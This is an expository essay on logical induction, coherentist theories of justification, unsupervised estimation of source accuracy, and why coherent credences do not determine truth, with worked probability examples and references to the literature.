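The provability induction theorem shows that logical inductors can become confident in theorems long before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove that it does so for every input. For any particular input n, running the program proves the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". The run may take an enormously long time, although the sentence itself is quick to write down. Whenever an efficient method can list a sequence of theorems like this, a logical inductor's credence in the nth theorem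 on day n approaches 1 as n grows, no matter how long the proofs take.

To see why, suppose the credence in the nth theorem on day n was below 0.9 infinitely often. A trader could buy one such share for at most 90 cents, wait until the proof appeared, gain at least ten cents, and then repeat this with the next such share. Because it holds only one unproved share at a time, it never risks more than 90 cents, while its total gains have no limit. If the first proof takes ten days, the next a thousand and the next a billion, the trader can wait, since the definition of exploitation sets no deadline. Checking what the deductive process has released might itself take too long for an efficient trader, so the trader in the proof spends a limited time on these checks each day and treats a share as unproved until a check has finished. It may therefore recognize a proof late, but never before the proof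 has appeared.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the way the reasoner learns to anticipate theorems to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones that he couldn't yet prove. The reasoner must also learn to anticipate theorems faster than one a day. An efficient method can list the even-numbered and odd-numbered theorems as separate sequences, which gives two theorems a day, and similar arguments give much faster rates.

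A closely related theorem justifies a credence of 0.1 that an unknown digit of pi is a 7, even though coherence forbids it. The theorem concerns a sequence of claims that certain digits of pi are 7s, at positions that grow so fast that nobody can calculate the digits in time. It assumes that no efficient strategy, even one that watches the prices, can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. A logical inductor's credence in the nth claim on day n then approaches 0.1. If it kept dropping below 0.08, a trader could buy at those times and make an average of at least two cents a share.

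Another theorem concerns sets of sentences of which exactly one is true. For the program above, these might be "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" on input n. Suppose their prices on day n add up to $1.20. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and eventually pay out one dollar, whichever output the program gives. If the prices add up to 90 cents, it can buy one of each instead. Since no trader can keep profiting this way forever, the sum on day n approaches 1, long before anyone has run the program. The reasoner described earlier, who was certain both that a program would output 0 on input 7 and that it would output 1, could still be a logical inductor, but it couldn't keep making the same mistake on input after input.

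The same holds for more complicated relationships. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true and nobody can tell which three, a logical inductor's seven credences eventually add up to about 3.

### Building a logical inductor

A market can meet this criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every deductive process, a computer program can produce a logical inductor. The program has three parts.

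MarketMaker takes as input a single trader's order for the day, expressed as a function of the prices, and sets prices against it. The method uses a map that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This map is continuous because the orders are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a solid cube of any finite dimension to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Here the cube has one dimension for each sentence in the order. At the prices given by the fixed point, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0, and none of these trades can make money in any world. For example, if a trader orders 0.7 − p shares at price p, the fixed point is $0.70, and if a trader buys "1 + 1 = 2" every day regardless of price, it is $1.

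A program can't always find such a point exactly, so MarketMaker searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. Over all days, the trader's gains total at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar.

TradingFirm reduces the problem of beating infinitely many traders to beating one. It goes through a list that pairs every program with every possible time limit, and so includes every efficient trader. It runs each program only for the time allowed. On day n, it combines the orders of the first n traders, giving less weight to those further down the list.

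If the firm only added orders together, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel out another's unlimited gains. A third part, Budgeter, prevents this by scaling down a trader's orders so that it can't lose more than a budget of b dollars in any plausible world. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader will need, so the firm includes each trader many times over, with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The version of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, the firm can never lose more than two dollars on the other versions combined.

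If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its versions within the firm would too. The firm's net worth would be at least a fixed fraction of that version's, minus two dollars, so the firm would also exploit the market. But MarketMaker sets each day's prices so that the firm never makes more than a dollar in total. Therefore no efficient trader exploits the market.

The firm itself is not an efficient trader, since it has to simulate so many others, and MarketMaker finds its prices by brute force. The construction proves that logical inductors exist, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

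### Does the betting idea explain anything?

The main argument for the criterion is that many desirable properties follow from it. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that various writers have wanted in a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed logical inductors to have two of these, computability and resistance to practical Dutch books. Ten more followed, including forms of calibration and of trust in one's own later beliefs. They compare this to the classic case for probability theory, in which a single rule against sure losses yields all the laws of probability. They acknowledge "ample room to disagree" about how well their algorithm achieves some of the ten, since some hold only in the long run.

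Logical inductors fail three of the other five. One requires that a reasoner who checks more and more instances of a general claim approach certainty in it, which is incompatible with being both computable and coherent in the limit. Logical inductors also don't run efficiently or choose which questions are worth thinking about. It remains unclear whether they can give sensible answers about impossible situations or explain why Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit supported general relativity.

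One reason for the ten successes is that traders don't have to be forecasters. Many ways of combining expert opinions rely on each expert to predict what will happen. But a trader can improve the market by noticing that the prices of A and not-A add up to less than a dollar, without knowing what A means. Each trader can therefore contribute one small piece of logical knowledge, and the prices have to reflect all of these pieces.

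It is less clear that this captures how mathematicians judge conjectures. In the discussion below Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield pointed to the role of analogy. Euler, for example, found the sum of the reciprocals of the squares by treating (sin x)/x like an ordinary polynomial, a step mathematicians could justify only much later. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that a logical inductor does learn some analogies. If an efficient method can list two sequences of sentences whose matching members are usually both true or both false, the inductor's credences in one sequence will come to reflect its credences in the other. Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use fit this form. He seems right about Euler, whose insight was to find the comparison, rather than to count how often it held.

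A more basic objection is that the Dutch book idea is unnecessary. We judge a reasoner by whether efficient traders can exploit it, presumably because we think a reasoner could realistically learn, given long enough, whatever an efficient program can work out. But we believe this is realistic because we have an algorithm that does it. On this view, we can choose a fair set of bookmakers only after finding out what a reasoner could realistically know, and by then we no longer need them.

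The criterion came first, as an idea about Dutch books, and the algorithm soon followed from the attempt to avoid them. The criterion also explains why the algorithm's many attractive properties occur together.

The proofs largely support this reply. Convergence, additivity and the anticipation of theorems share a basis, since a failure of any of them would give some trader unlimited profits. But the objection is right that the betting argument doesn't determine which traders to consider. It shows only what follows once we have decided which patterns a reasoner ought to notice. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly for mathematical convenience, and note that a stricter limit would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

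### Guarantees without dates

The criterion's biggest weakness is that it doesn't constrain credences on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change a logical inductor's credences on finitely many days, in any way, the result is still a logical inductor. We could set every credence to zero on day 23, or for the first billion days. Traders might make a lot of money from this, but only a finite amount, and exploitation requires unlimited gains.

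The logical induction criterion is a very different test from coherence. We can show that somebody's credences are incoherent by examining a few of them on one day. But no finite record of a reasoner's credences could show whether it is a logical inductor, because however it has behaved so far, it might behave differently from tomorrow onwards.

There is no general way to calculate how long a logical inductor needs to become reliable, so we cannot fix this problem that way. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin of error, and output a day after which, if the sentence was a theorem, the inductor's credence in it would always be within that margin of 1. We could then find out whether any given sentence was a theorem by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof, and the other for a margin and a day, later than the program's output for that margin, on which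 the credence fell short of 1 by at least that margin.

If the sentence is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds and the search for a shortfall never does. If it isn't, a logical inductor's credence in it settles somewhere below 1, so the search for a shortfall eventually succeeds. Either way, we would find out in a finite time whether the sentence is a theorem. But no program can decide, for every sentence, whether it follows from axioms as strong as those of Peano arithmetic, so no program can compute the days by which a logical inductor will have learned each theorem. The inductor may still learn some theorems quickly.

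Mercier and colleagues criticise guarantees of this kind, though with a different target. They show that programs can approach credences that obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a credence of 1, as long as we don't ask how close the program has got. They consider this useless in practice: "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile." Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually have some idea how quickly their errors shrink as the sample grows. The criticism applies to the credences that a logical inductor eventually settles on. However, a logical inductor must also get things right along the way, for example by anticipating theorems before their proofs arrive, although provability induction gives no date by which this must begin.

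Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that theorists could use logical inductors in place of perfect Bayesians when modelling reasoners with limited time. They never intended logical inductors for practical use, and the idea still has the same theoretical role a decade later. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, introduces logical induction after discussing FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. FairBot either finds a proof within its time limit or doesn't, whereas a logical inductor would have a credence in the meantime.

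*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives up the infinite run of days to get a number that researchers can calculate. It defines the exploitability of a language model's credences as the largest profit a trader could guarantee from one set of trades totalling at most one share. If a model has a credence of 0.6 in both A and not-A, the trader can sell half a share of each for 60 cents in total and will have to pay out 50 cents whichever is true, so the exploitability is 0.10. If the model gives the same statement different credences when it is rephrased or translated, traders can also profit by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher. Like Garrabrant and colleagues, the paper considers limited classes of traders as well as unlimited ones. But its measure applies to credences at a single moment, so a model could score perfectly without ever learning to anticipate a proof.

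## Agreement among beliefs as evidence of truth

One person's beliefs may fit together because that person has arranged them to, but it is harder to explain why people who have never spoken to each other tell the same story, unless the story is true. The philosopher C. I. Lewis built an argument on this in 1946. He considered several rather unreliable witnesses who independently describe the same event. Each report alone may count for little, and the event may have been improbable to begin with, but a false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes Lewis's conclusion that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely".

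Lewis thought each witness needed at least a little credibility from the start. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, when defending coherentism, the view that our beliefs are justified by how they fit together. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if we would have given no weight to any of them alone.

### Two witnesses and a yes-or-no question

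Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that two witnesses each give the right answer 60 percent of the time, independently of each other. If the answer is yes, they both say yes with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If it is no, they both say yes with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. After hearing two yeses, our credence in yes should be

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69.

The same calculation for other witnesses gives these credences in yes:

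| How often each witness is right | One says yes | Two say yes | Five say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 12% |

If witnesses are right only 40 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, then the more of them agree, the more confident we should be that they are wrong.

The witnesses who are right half the time are a problem for BonJour, because agreement can add to the credibility witnesses already have but can't create it. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that agreement doesn't make worthless witnesses credible, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. If a report doesn't change the probability of an event, the witness is equally likely to make that report whether or not the event happened. Suppose the witnesses are also independent, meaning that once we know whether the event happened, learning one report doesn't change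 the probability of the other. Then the pair of reports is also equally likely whether or not the event happened, so their agreement isn't evidence that it did.

Lewis's point about the number of possible stories still matters. Suppose one of ten suspects committed a crime, and each witness names the culprit only 30 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. One witness who names Smith raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10 to 30 percent. A second who names him raises it to 62 percent and a third to 86 percent, although each is usually wrong.

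In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), William Roche discusses a case with ten suspects and witnesses who are as likely to be liars as truth-tellers. Roche reads BonJour as requiring only that a single report be no more likely true than false. One report that Smith is guilty meets this requirement even though it raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10 percent to 50, and a second raises it to 90. BonJour's claim is correct on this reading, but even a single report is considerable evidence.

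The result also depends on what we mean by independence. The encyclopedia notes that Lewis's definition was weaker than the one in the proofs, and that BonJour's claim is consistent with it. To see how a weaker definition can help, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that both witnesses always tell the truth and a 90 percent chance that both always lie, each choosing a wrong name at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability of his guilt stays at 10 percent. If both name him, it rises to 50 percent, because two liars seldom choose the same name. On a yes-or-no question, however, the second report would add nothing, because there is only one wrong answer and both liars would give it.

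Huemer later decided that the 1997 proof did not refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he proposes a different definition of single witnesses lacking credibility, which is that a claim's probability stays the same if one witness asserts it and the other doesn't. Under this definition, agreement can raise the probability. But the witnesses who are right 60 percent of the time also meet it, and few people would say that they have no credibility. If one says yes and the other says no, their reports cancel out and the probability of yes stays at 50 percent. Huemer's defence is also limited, and he still doesn't find coherentism plausible.

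Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, replaces probability with Paul Thagard's method of counting explanations. A set of accepted claims scores one point for each accepted explanation of an accepted fact, and one for each conflict it resolves by accepting one claim and rejecting its rival. With a single report, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" both score two, so the report favours neither. With several reports, truthfulness scores higher because it also explains why they match. This captures BonJour's intuition. But the tie represents our ignorance about the witness, which is different from knowing that the witness is guessing. Probability can represent such ignorance too, as the case of the two possible liars shows.

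### Why no measure of mutual support tracks truth

Beliefs can also fit together without having the same content. For example, someone might believe that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun used, and that he deposited a large sum the next day. Each of these claims makes the others more likely. Philosophers in this debate call this coherence, but "mutual support" is a less confusing name because "coherence" can also mean obeying the laws of probability.

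One way to measure mutual support is to divide the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, proposed by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all are true by what it would be if the statements were independent. Coherentists want a measure on which more mutual support always means a higher probability of truth, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no such measure exists, and Olsson proved a similar result in 2005.

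Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, illustrate their proof with two sets of three statements. Each statement comes from a different source, and the sources are independent and equally reliable. Let x be the probability that a source reports a statement if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the statement is true. A source's reliability is then 1 − x. If a_i is the initial probability that exactly i of the three statements are false, our credence in all three after hearing the reports is

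a_0 / (a_0 + a_1x + a_2x² + a_3x³).

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | Credence at reliability 0.9 | Credence at reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Reliable sources seldom make two mistakes, so the main danger is a single false statement, which is less likely in set B. Poor sources often make two mistakes, and two false statements are much more likely in set B. A measure that ranks A above B therefore gives the wrong answer for reliable sources, and the opposite ranking gives the wrong answer for poor ones. The proof assumes that mutual support depends only on the probabilities of the statements and that we can always rank one set against another. Requiring both sets to be equally probable beforehand doesn't help, since both start at 0.05. That requirement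 does remove the problem for the coherentist when each set has only two statements.

Olsson's proof requires only two witnesses who say the same thing. It covers any measure that varies with the probabilities we start from, and it allows our opinion of the witnesses to change as they report. To see why the problem arises, suppose each witness has a 20 percent chance of knowing who committed a crime, and otherwise picks a suspect at random. If two witnesses agree, they are right with probability 69 percent when there are two suspects, but only 58 percent when there are ten. If each has a 50 percent chance of knowing, the order reverses, and the figures are 90 and 93 percent. Agreement on one name out of ten is more surprising, but each name is also less probable to begin with. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses are to know who did it, not on what they say.

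Coherentists have several replies. Bovens and Hartmann themselves would give up the assumption that we can rank every pair of sets. Meijs and Douven suggest various ways to avoid both results in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007). Huemer takes one of these, counting other things as equal only if each statement in one set starts out as probable as its counterpart in the other. This would rule out comparing two suspects with ten. But according to the encyclopedia, if we hold enough things fixed, mutual support will indicate truth merely by definition.

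Other coherentists accept the proofs but deny that they matter much in practice. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that, for almost all the established measures, the set of statements with more mutual support is usually more probable. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a measure of how much more the statements overlap than unrelated statements with the same probabilities would. They use simulations to argue that mutual support is probably our best guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence. This is a reasonable defence of a rule of thumb, although how often the rule works depends on which cases the simulation includes.

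Huemer's strongest objection is that the evidence we get from reports depends on their sources as well as their content. Two people who independently assert something give us better evidence than one person who asserts it twice, even though the statements are the same. So to judge how strongly agreement supports a claim, we need to know how reliable the sources are and whether they are independent.

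### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If we can assume independence, we can estimate reliability from the reports themselves. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to do this for medical records when nobody knows the patient's true condition. The method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority opinion. It uses these answers to estimate how often each observer is wrong, then uses the error rates to improve the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A bad first guess can lead to a poor solution.

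A short calculation is enough for yes-or-no questions with three sources. Suppose three doctors, Ana, Ben and Cleo, examine the same large pile of X-rays for fractures. Half the X-rays show a fracture, each doctor says yes half the time, and their errors are independent. If we record yes as +1 and no as −1, multiplying a doctor's answer by the correct one gives +1 when the doctor is right and −1 when the doctor is wrong. The average of these products is the doctor's correlation with the truth, which is 0.6 for a doctor who is right 80 percent of the time.

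We can't calculate these scores without labels, but we can multiply Ana's answers by Ben's. The result equals the product of their two scores, because the truth appears twice and its square is always 1. Since their errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. If c_A, c_B and c_C are the three doctors' correlations with the truth, their correlations with each other are therefore

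r_AB = c_A × c_B, r_AC = c_A × c_C, r_BC = c_B × c_C.

Suppose we observe correlations of 0.24 between Ana and Ben, 0.12 between Ana and Cleo, and 0.08 between Ben and Cleo. Then

c_A² = (r_AB × r_AC) / r_BC = (0.24 × 0.12) / 0.08 = 0.36,

so Ana's correlation with the truth is either 0.6 or −0.6. Ben's is then 0.4 or −0.4, and Cleo's is 0.2 or −0.2, with the same sign as Ana's. Two doctors would not have been enough, because we would have had one equation with two unknowns.

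The three doctors are right 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time if the sign is positive, and 20, 30 and 40 percent of the time if it is negative. The first two, Ana and Ben, agree on 62 percent of the X-rays in both cases, so more X-rays wouldn't show which sign is correct. Adding doctors wouldn't help either, because reversing everyone's accuracy leaves every pair's agreement unchanged. Coherent credences have a similar symmetry. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) chooses the sign by assuming that more than half the sources do better than chance.

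Knowing roughly how often the right answer is yes could also settle the sign. Jaffe and colleagues show how to estimate that share from agreement among three sources at a time. Reversing all the accuracies would turn an estimate of 10 percent into 90, so if the questions were about whether patients had a disease, someone who knew the disease was rare could reject the reversed solution. But this doesn't work when yes and no are equally common.

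The method can work well when its assumptions hold. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) simulated 100 sources answering 600 questions, with accuracies spread evenly between 30 and 80 percent. The method picked out the most accurate source at least 80 percent of the time and ranked it among the top five more than 99 percent of the time. The paper's weighted vote, which gives more influence to sources that seem more accurate, did significantly better than a simple majority vote.

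Logical relations between questions can also help in estimating how accurate sources are. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combined agreement between sources with checks for contradictory answers, and its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies on four real datasets.

### When the sources share their mistakes

Now suppose that Ben and Cleo trained at the same hospital and picked up some of the same bad habits. Ben is still right 70 percent of the time and Cleo 60 percent, but they are both wrong on 18 percent of the X-rays, instead of the 12 percent expected by chance. This raises the correlation between their answers from 0.08 to 0.32 and makes the calculation badly wrong.

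| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if Ben and Cleo share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Ben | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Cleo | 60% | 60% | 70% |

The best doctor now looks like the worst. We can't detect the problem from the correlations, because independent doctors with accuracies of 65, 90 and 70 percent would produce the same three correlations.

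With more sources, the correlations have to satisfy additional equations, so we can sometimes detect shared errors. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) looks for groups of sources that depend on one another, then accounts for those groups when estimating accuracy. This replaces full independence with a weaker assumption about how the groups work, but different accuracies can still sometimes produce the same answers.

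Parisi and colleagues also simulated what they call a cartel, a group of sources that all aim at some target other than the truth. When a fifth of the sources belonged to a cartel whose target was unrelated to the truth, the weighted vote was still almost perfectly accurate, while a simple majority vote was much less accurate. Once the cartel was large enough, every method failed. Honest sources can form a cartel if they all learned from the same faulty textbook. If every source had learned from that textbook and departed from it independently, the equations would fit perfectly, but they would measure how closely each source followed the textbook. Schemes that pay people for agreeing with one another have the same weakness.

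Language models often make the same errors, so it is risky to treat their agreement as evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on a large collection of tests and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different companies could also be highly confident in the same wrong answers, but its sample was too small to show that they shared more errors than expected by chance.

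In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote often didn't select it.

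## Why coherence leaves the truth open

Agreement between independent sources can be evidence of the truth if we already know something about the sources, such as that most do better than chance. We have no such background knowledge about one person's coherent credences, so on their own they are very little evidence of what is true.

The statements "it rained in Lisbon yesterday" and "it rained in Oslo yesterday" are logically independent, so there are four consistent worlds, one for each combination of true and false. If someone is certain that it rained in neither city, they give a credence of 1 to the world where both statements are false and 0 to the other three. These credences are coherent because none is negative and they sum to 1, so no bookmaker can find a set of bets that the person considers fair but that loses them money in every world. But if it actually rained in both cities,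 the person has a credence of 0 in two true statements, which gives a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

Any two numbers from 0 to 1 are coherent credences in these two statements. The table shows the Brier scores of a few pairs.

| Credence in Lisbon rain | Credence in Oslo rain | Score if it rained in both | Only in Lisbon | Only in Oslo | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
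| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.725 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.425 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Exchanging one world for another

A coherent reasoner's credence in a statement is the total weight of the worlds in which the statement is true. If we swap the weights of any two consistent worlds, no weight becomes negative and the sum is still 1, so the new credences are coherent too.

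The exchange also preserves every logical relation. If we treat a statement X as the set of worlds in which it is true, and write X* for the same set with u and v exchanged, then the new credence in X is the old credence in X*. If every world in X is also in Y, then every world in X* is also in Y*, so X implies Y exactly when X* implies Y*. The same reasoning covers "and", "or" and "not". A test that uses only the credences and the logical relations between statements must therefore give the same result before and after the exchange.

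Suppose u is the true world and a reasoner is certain of it. After the exchange, the reasoner is certain of v. So if someone who knows everything passes a test of this kind, someone who is certain of any other consistent world passes too. A test can avoid this only by singling out a statement, for example with a label that demands a high credence in rain in Lisbon.

In one special case, we exchange every world with its opposite, so each statement swaps credences with its negation and a credence of p becomes 1 − p. The credences of 0.9 and 0.8 in the table become 0.1 and 0.2. The result is coherent for the two cities because the opposite of each consistent world is also consistent, but this isn't always so. With a die, credences of 1/6 in a six and 1/2 in an even number would become 5/6 and 1/2, which is incoherent because every six is even. Checking for coherence can therefore detect a complete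 reversal, but it doesn't detect every exchange. If we exchange the weight of the world where the die shows a six with the weight of the world where it shows an odd number, the credence in a six rises to 1/2 and the credence in an even number to 5/6, which are coherent but far too high for a fair die.

The argument works only when there are at least two consistent worlds, so it doesn't apply to a digit of pi, which is the same in every consistent world. Coherence then allows only the correct answer, but only someone who has calculated the digit can know what it is.

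### Everyone expects to be the most accurate

A reasoner without labels can only estimate the accuracy of its credences by using those same credences. This limits how much accuracy can help it choose between coherent credences, even though accuracy measures closeness to the truth.

Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain expects a Brier score of 0.09 for themselves and 0.73 for someone with a credence of 0.1. The second person expects the reverse. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, coherent reasoners expect their own credences to score better than any others. The theorem of Predd and colleagues doesn't show whose credence is more accurate either, because it guarantees an improvement only for incoherent reasoners.

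Favouring whoever expects the best score would make things worse, because anyone who is certain expects a perfect score, including the person who was certain of dry weather in two cities.

### Attempts to break the tie

The principle of indifference gives equal credence to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour one. For the two cities, each world gets a credence of a quarter, and rain in each city gets a half. These are the only credences that stay the same however the worlds are swapped. They are also the most cautious, because they score 0.25 whatever the weather, and any other pair could score worse.

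But applying indifference requires a list of possibilities. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, gives the example of a number drawn at random from 1 to 10. We learn that it is no higher than 5, which seems to favour "it is odd" over "it is between 4 and 7". If we give equal credence to the five remaining numbers, the two hypotheses get 3/5 and 2/5. If we instead count "a 4 on a rainy day" and "a 4 on a dry day" as separate possibilities and don't divide the other numbers, six possibilities remain, each hypothesis covers three of them, and the evidence favours neither. We can reject this second list only because we were told that the draw was random, which makes the ten numbers equally likely.

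Indifference between worlds also makes it impossible to learn from experience. If every sequence of eleven coin tosses has the same credence, only two sequences are left after ten heads in a row, one ending in heads and the other in tails. Their credences remain equal, so the credence in another head is still 1/2. If we are instead indifferent about the number of heads, from none to eleven, the sequence of eleven heads gets a credence of 1/12. The eleven sequences with a single tail share 1/12, so each gets 1/132. After ten heads, the credence in another is then 11/12. Each starting point treats all the items on a list equally, either the sequences or the numbers of heads, and coherence doesn't determine which list to use.

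Titelbaum concludes from cases like this that evidence rules out some worlds but doesn't rank the ones that remain. If some of the remaining worlds now look better than others, they must have had an advantage before the evidence arrived. Titelbaum proves that a test that treats all properties alike can't yield the result that evidence favours one hypothesis over another when the evidence and hypotheses are logically independent. For any such case, we can find an equally expressive language in which swapping some words turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged.

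The classic illustration is Nelson Goodman's word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say the start of 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We expect emeralds first examined in 2101 to be green, but why not expect them to be grue, and so blue?

Preferring "green" to "grue" because it is simpler assumes that the world is simple in our language, or in one much like it. Somebody who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the reverse, would need a date to define "green". Theorists of prediction measure simplicity by the length of computer programs, and Garrabrant and colleagues list a preference for simpler hypotheses among the attractions of one such scheme, the universal semimeasure. But program length also depends on the language. Changing the programming language changes the length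 of the shortest program for anything by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be larger than all the data we will ever have.

We can't exclude "grue" just because its definition is complicated or mentions a date. As Titelbaum points out, we use "bilaterally symmetrical", which is complicated to define in terms of left fins and right fins. For centuries, Aristotelian physicists accepted a law that depended on location, holding that objects naturally move in straight lines below the moon and in circles above it. While Titelbaum was in graduate school, "at home" referred to three different places at different times, yet "at home tonight" was an excellent prediction throughout.

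The philosopher David Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, and that our words tend to refer to the more natural ones. Meanings fixed in this way would give a different answer to the exchange argument. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 wherever ours is 0.9. If meanings can vary freely, this person may be using "rain" for dry weather and agree with us completely, but if "rain" means rain for both of us, one of us is badly wrong. Fixed meanings determine what would make a belief true but not whether it is true, and whatever fixes them, such as the weather in which people learned the word, lies outside the credences.

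They also don't tell us which of our words refer to natural properties. In the late eighteenth century, a chemist might have wondered whether "phlogiston" or "oxygen" named something real. "Phlogiston" was the more established word, but that was no reason to trust it. Lewis would have told the chemist to see which word featured in the best-supported theory. Titelbaum objects that this is circular, because we need to know which properties are natural before we can say which theory the evidence supports.

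In 1980, Lewis also proposed a principle that ties credence to chance. If you know that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and you have no inside information about the outcome, your credence in heads should be 0.7. Very few people other than de Finetti would deny this, but you can't use the principle to find out what the chances are. Someone who is mistakenly certain that a fair coin has no chance of landing heads, and bets accordingly, still obeys it.

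Titelbaum allows that someone might know without evidence which properties are special, but he doubts it. He concludes that what evidence supports usually depends on something about the person assessing it.

### Shared evidence and its conditions

Subjective Bayesians can accept this conclusion, because they never claimed that coherence singles out one set of credences. They argue that people who start with different opinions will come to agree as they share more evidence. L. J. Savage gave a version of this reply in 1954 to statisticians who thought subjective probabilities had no place in science.

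Suppose a coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, but nobody knows which side. Mia's credence that it favours heads is 0.9 and Tom's is 0.1. Each head doubles their odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. After 30 tosses with 20 heads, both have multiplied their odds by 2^10, or 1,024. Mia's credence is now 0.9999 and Tom's is 0.991.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues explain it in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*. Two people watch the same endless series of observations, and we measure their disagreement by the largest gap between their credences in any event the observations could settle. If the two gave zero credence to exactly the same events at the start, both are certain that this gap will shrink to zero.

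Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a similar theorem for a language that can express arithmetic as well as observations. They showed that a reasoner's credence in each hypothesis will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds to which the reasoner gives zero credence. They also showed that the forecasts of two suitable reasoners will converge on each other, though not necessarily on a fixed value. If heads and tails keep alternating, both reasoners' forecasts for the next toss may swing back and forth forever while the gap between them shrinks toward zero.

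These theorems apply only when the evidence can distinguish between the hypotheses. Gaifman and Snir require that, for any two different worlds, some observation in the series would differ between them. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) describes a case where the evidence can't distinguish the hypotheses, in which a coin might be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. If Mia thinks it is a dime and Tom thinks it is a quarter, the results of a million tosses won't bring them closer to agreement on this, because the results are equally probable for each denomination.

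The reasoners also have to agree on what is possible (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). This condition is stricter than it sounds because it covers infinite series as well as finite ones. Suppose one person is certain that a coin has a 0.50 chance of heads on every toss, and another is certain that the chance is 0.51. Both regard every finite sequence of heads and tails as possible. But the first gives zero credence to a long-run frequency of 0.51 and the second gives zero to 0.50, so they will never agree, however many tosses they see.

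As a remedy, Cisewski and colleagues suggest that each person mix in a little of the other's opinion. If both give 99 percent weight to their own view and 1 percent to the other's, they meet the condition, and enough tosses will bring them into agreement. This can only help with possibilities that somebody in the group has thought of. Gaifman and Snir found that keeping more hypotheses open requires credences that are harder to define, and that any credences definable in the language of arithmetic are closed to some hypothesis that their language can express.

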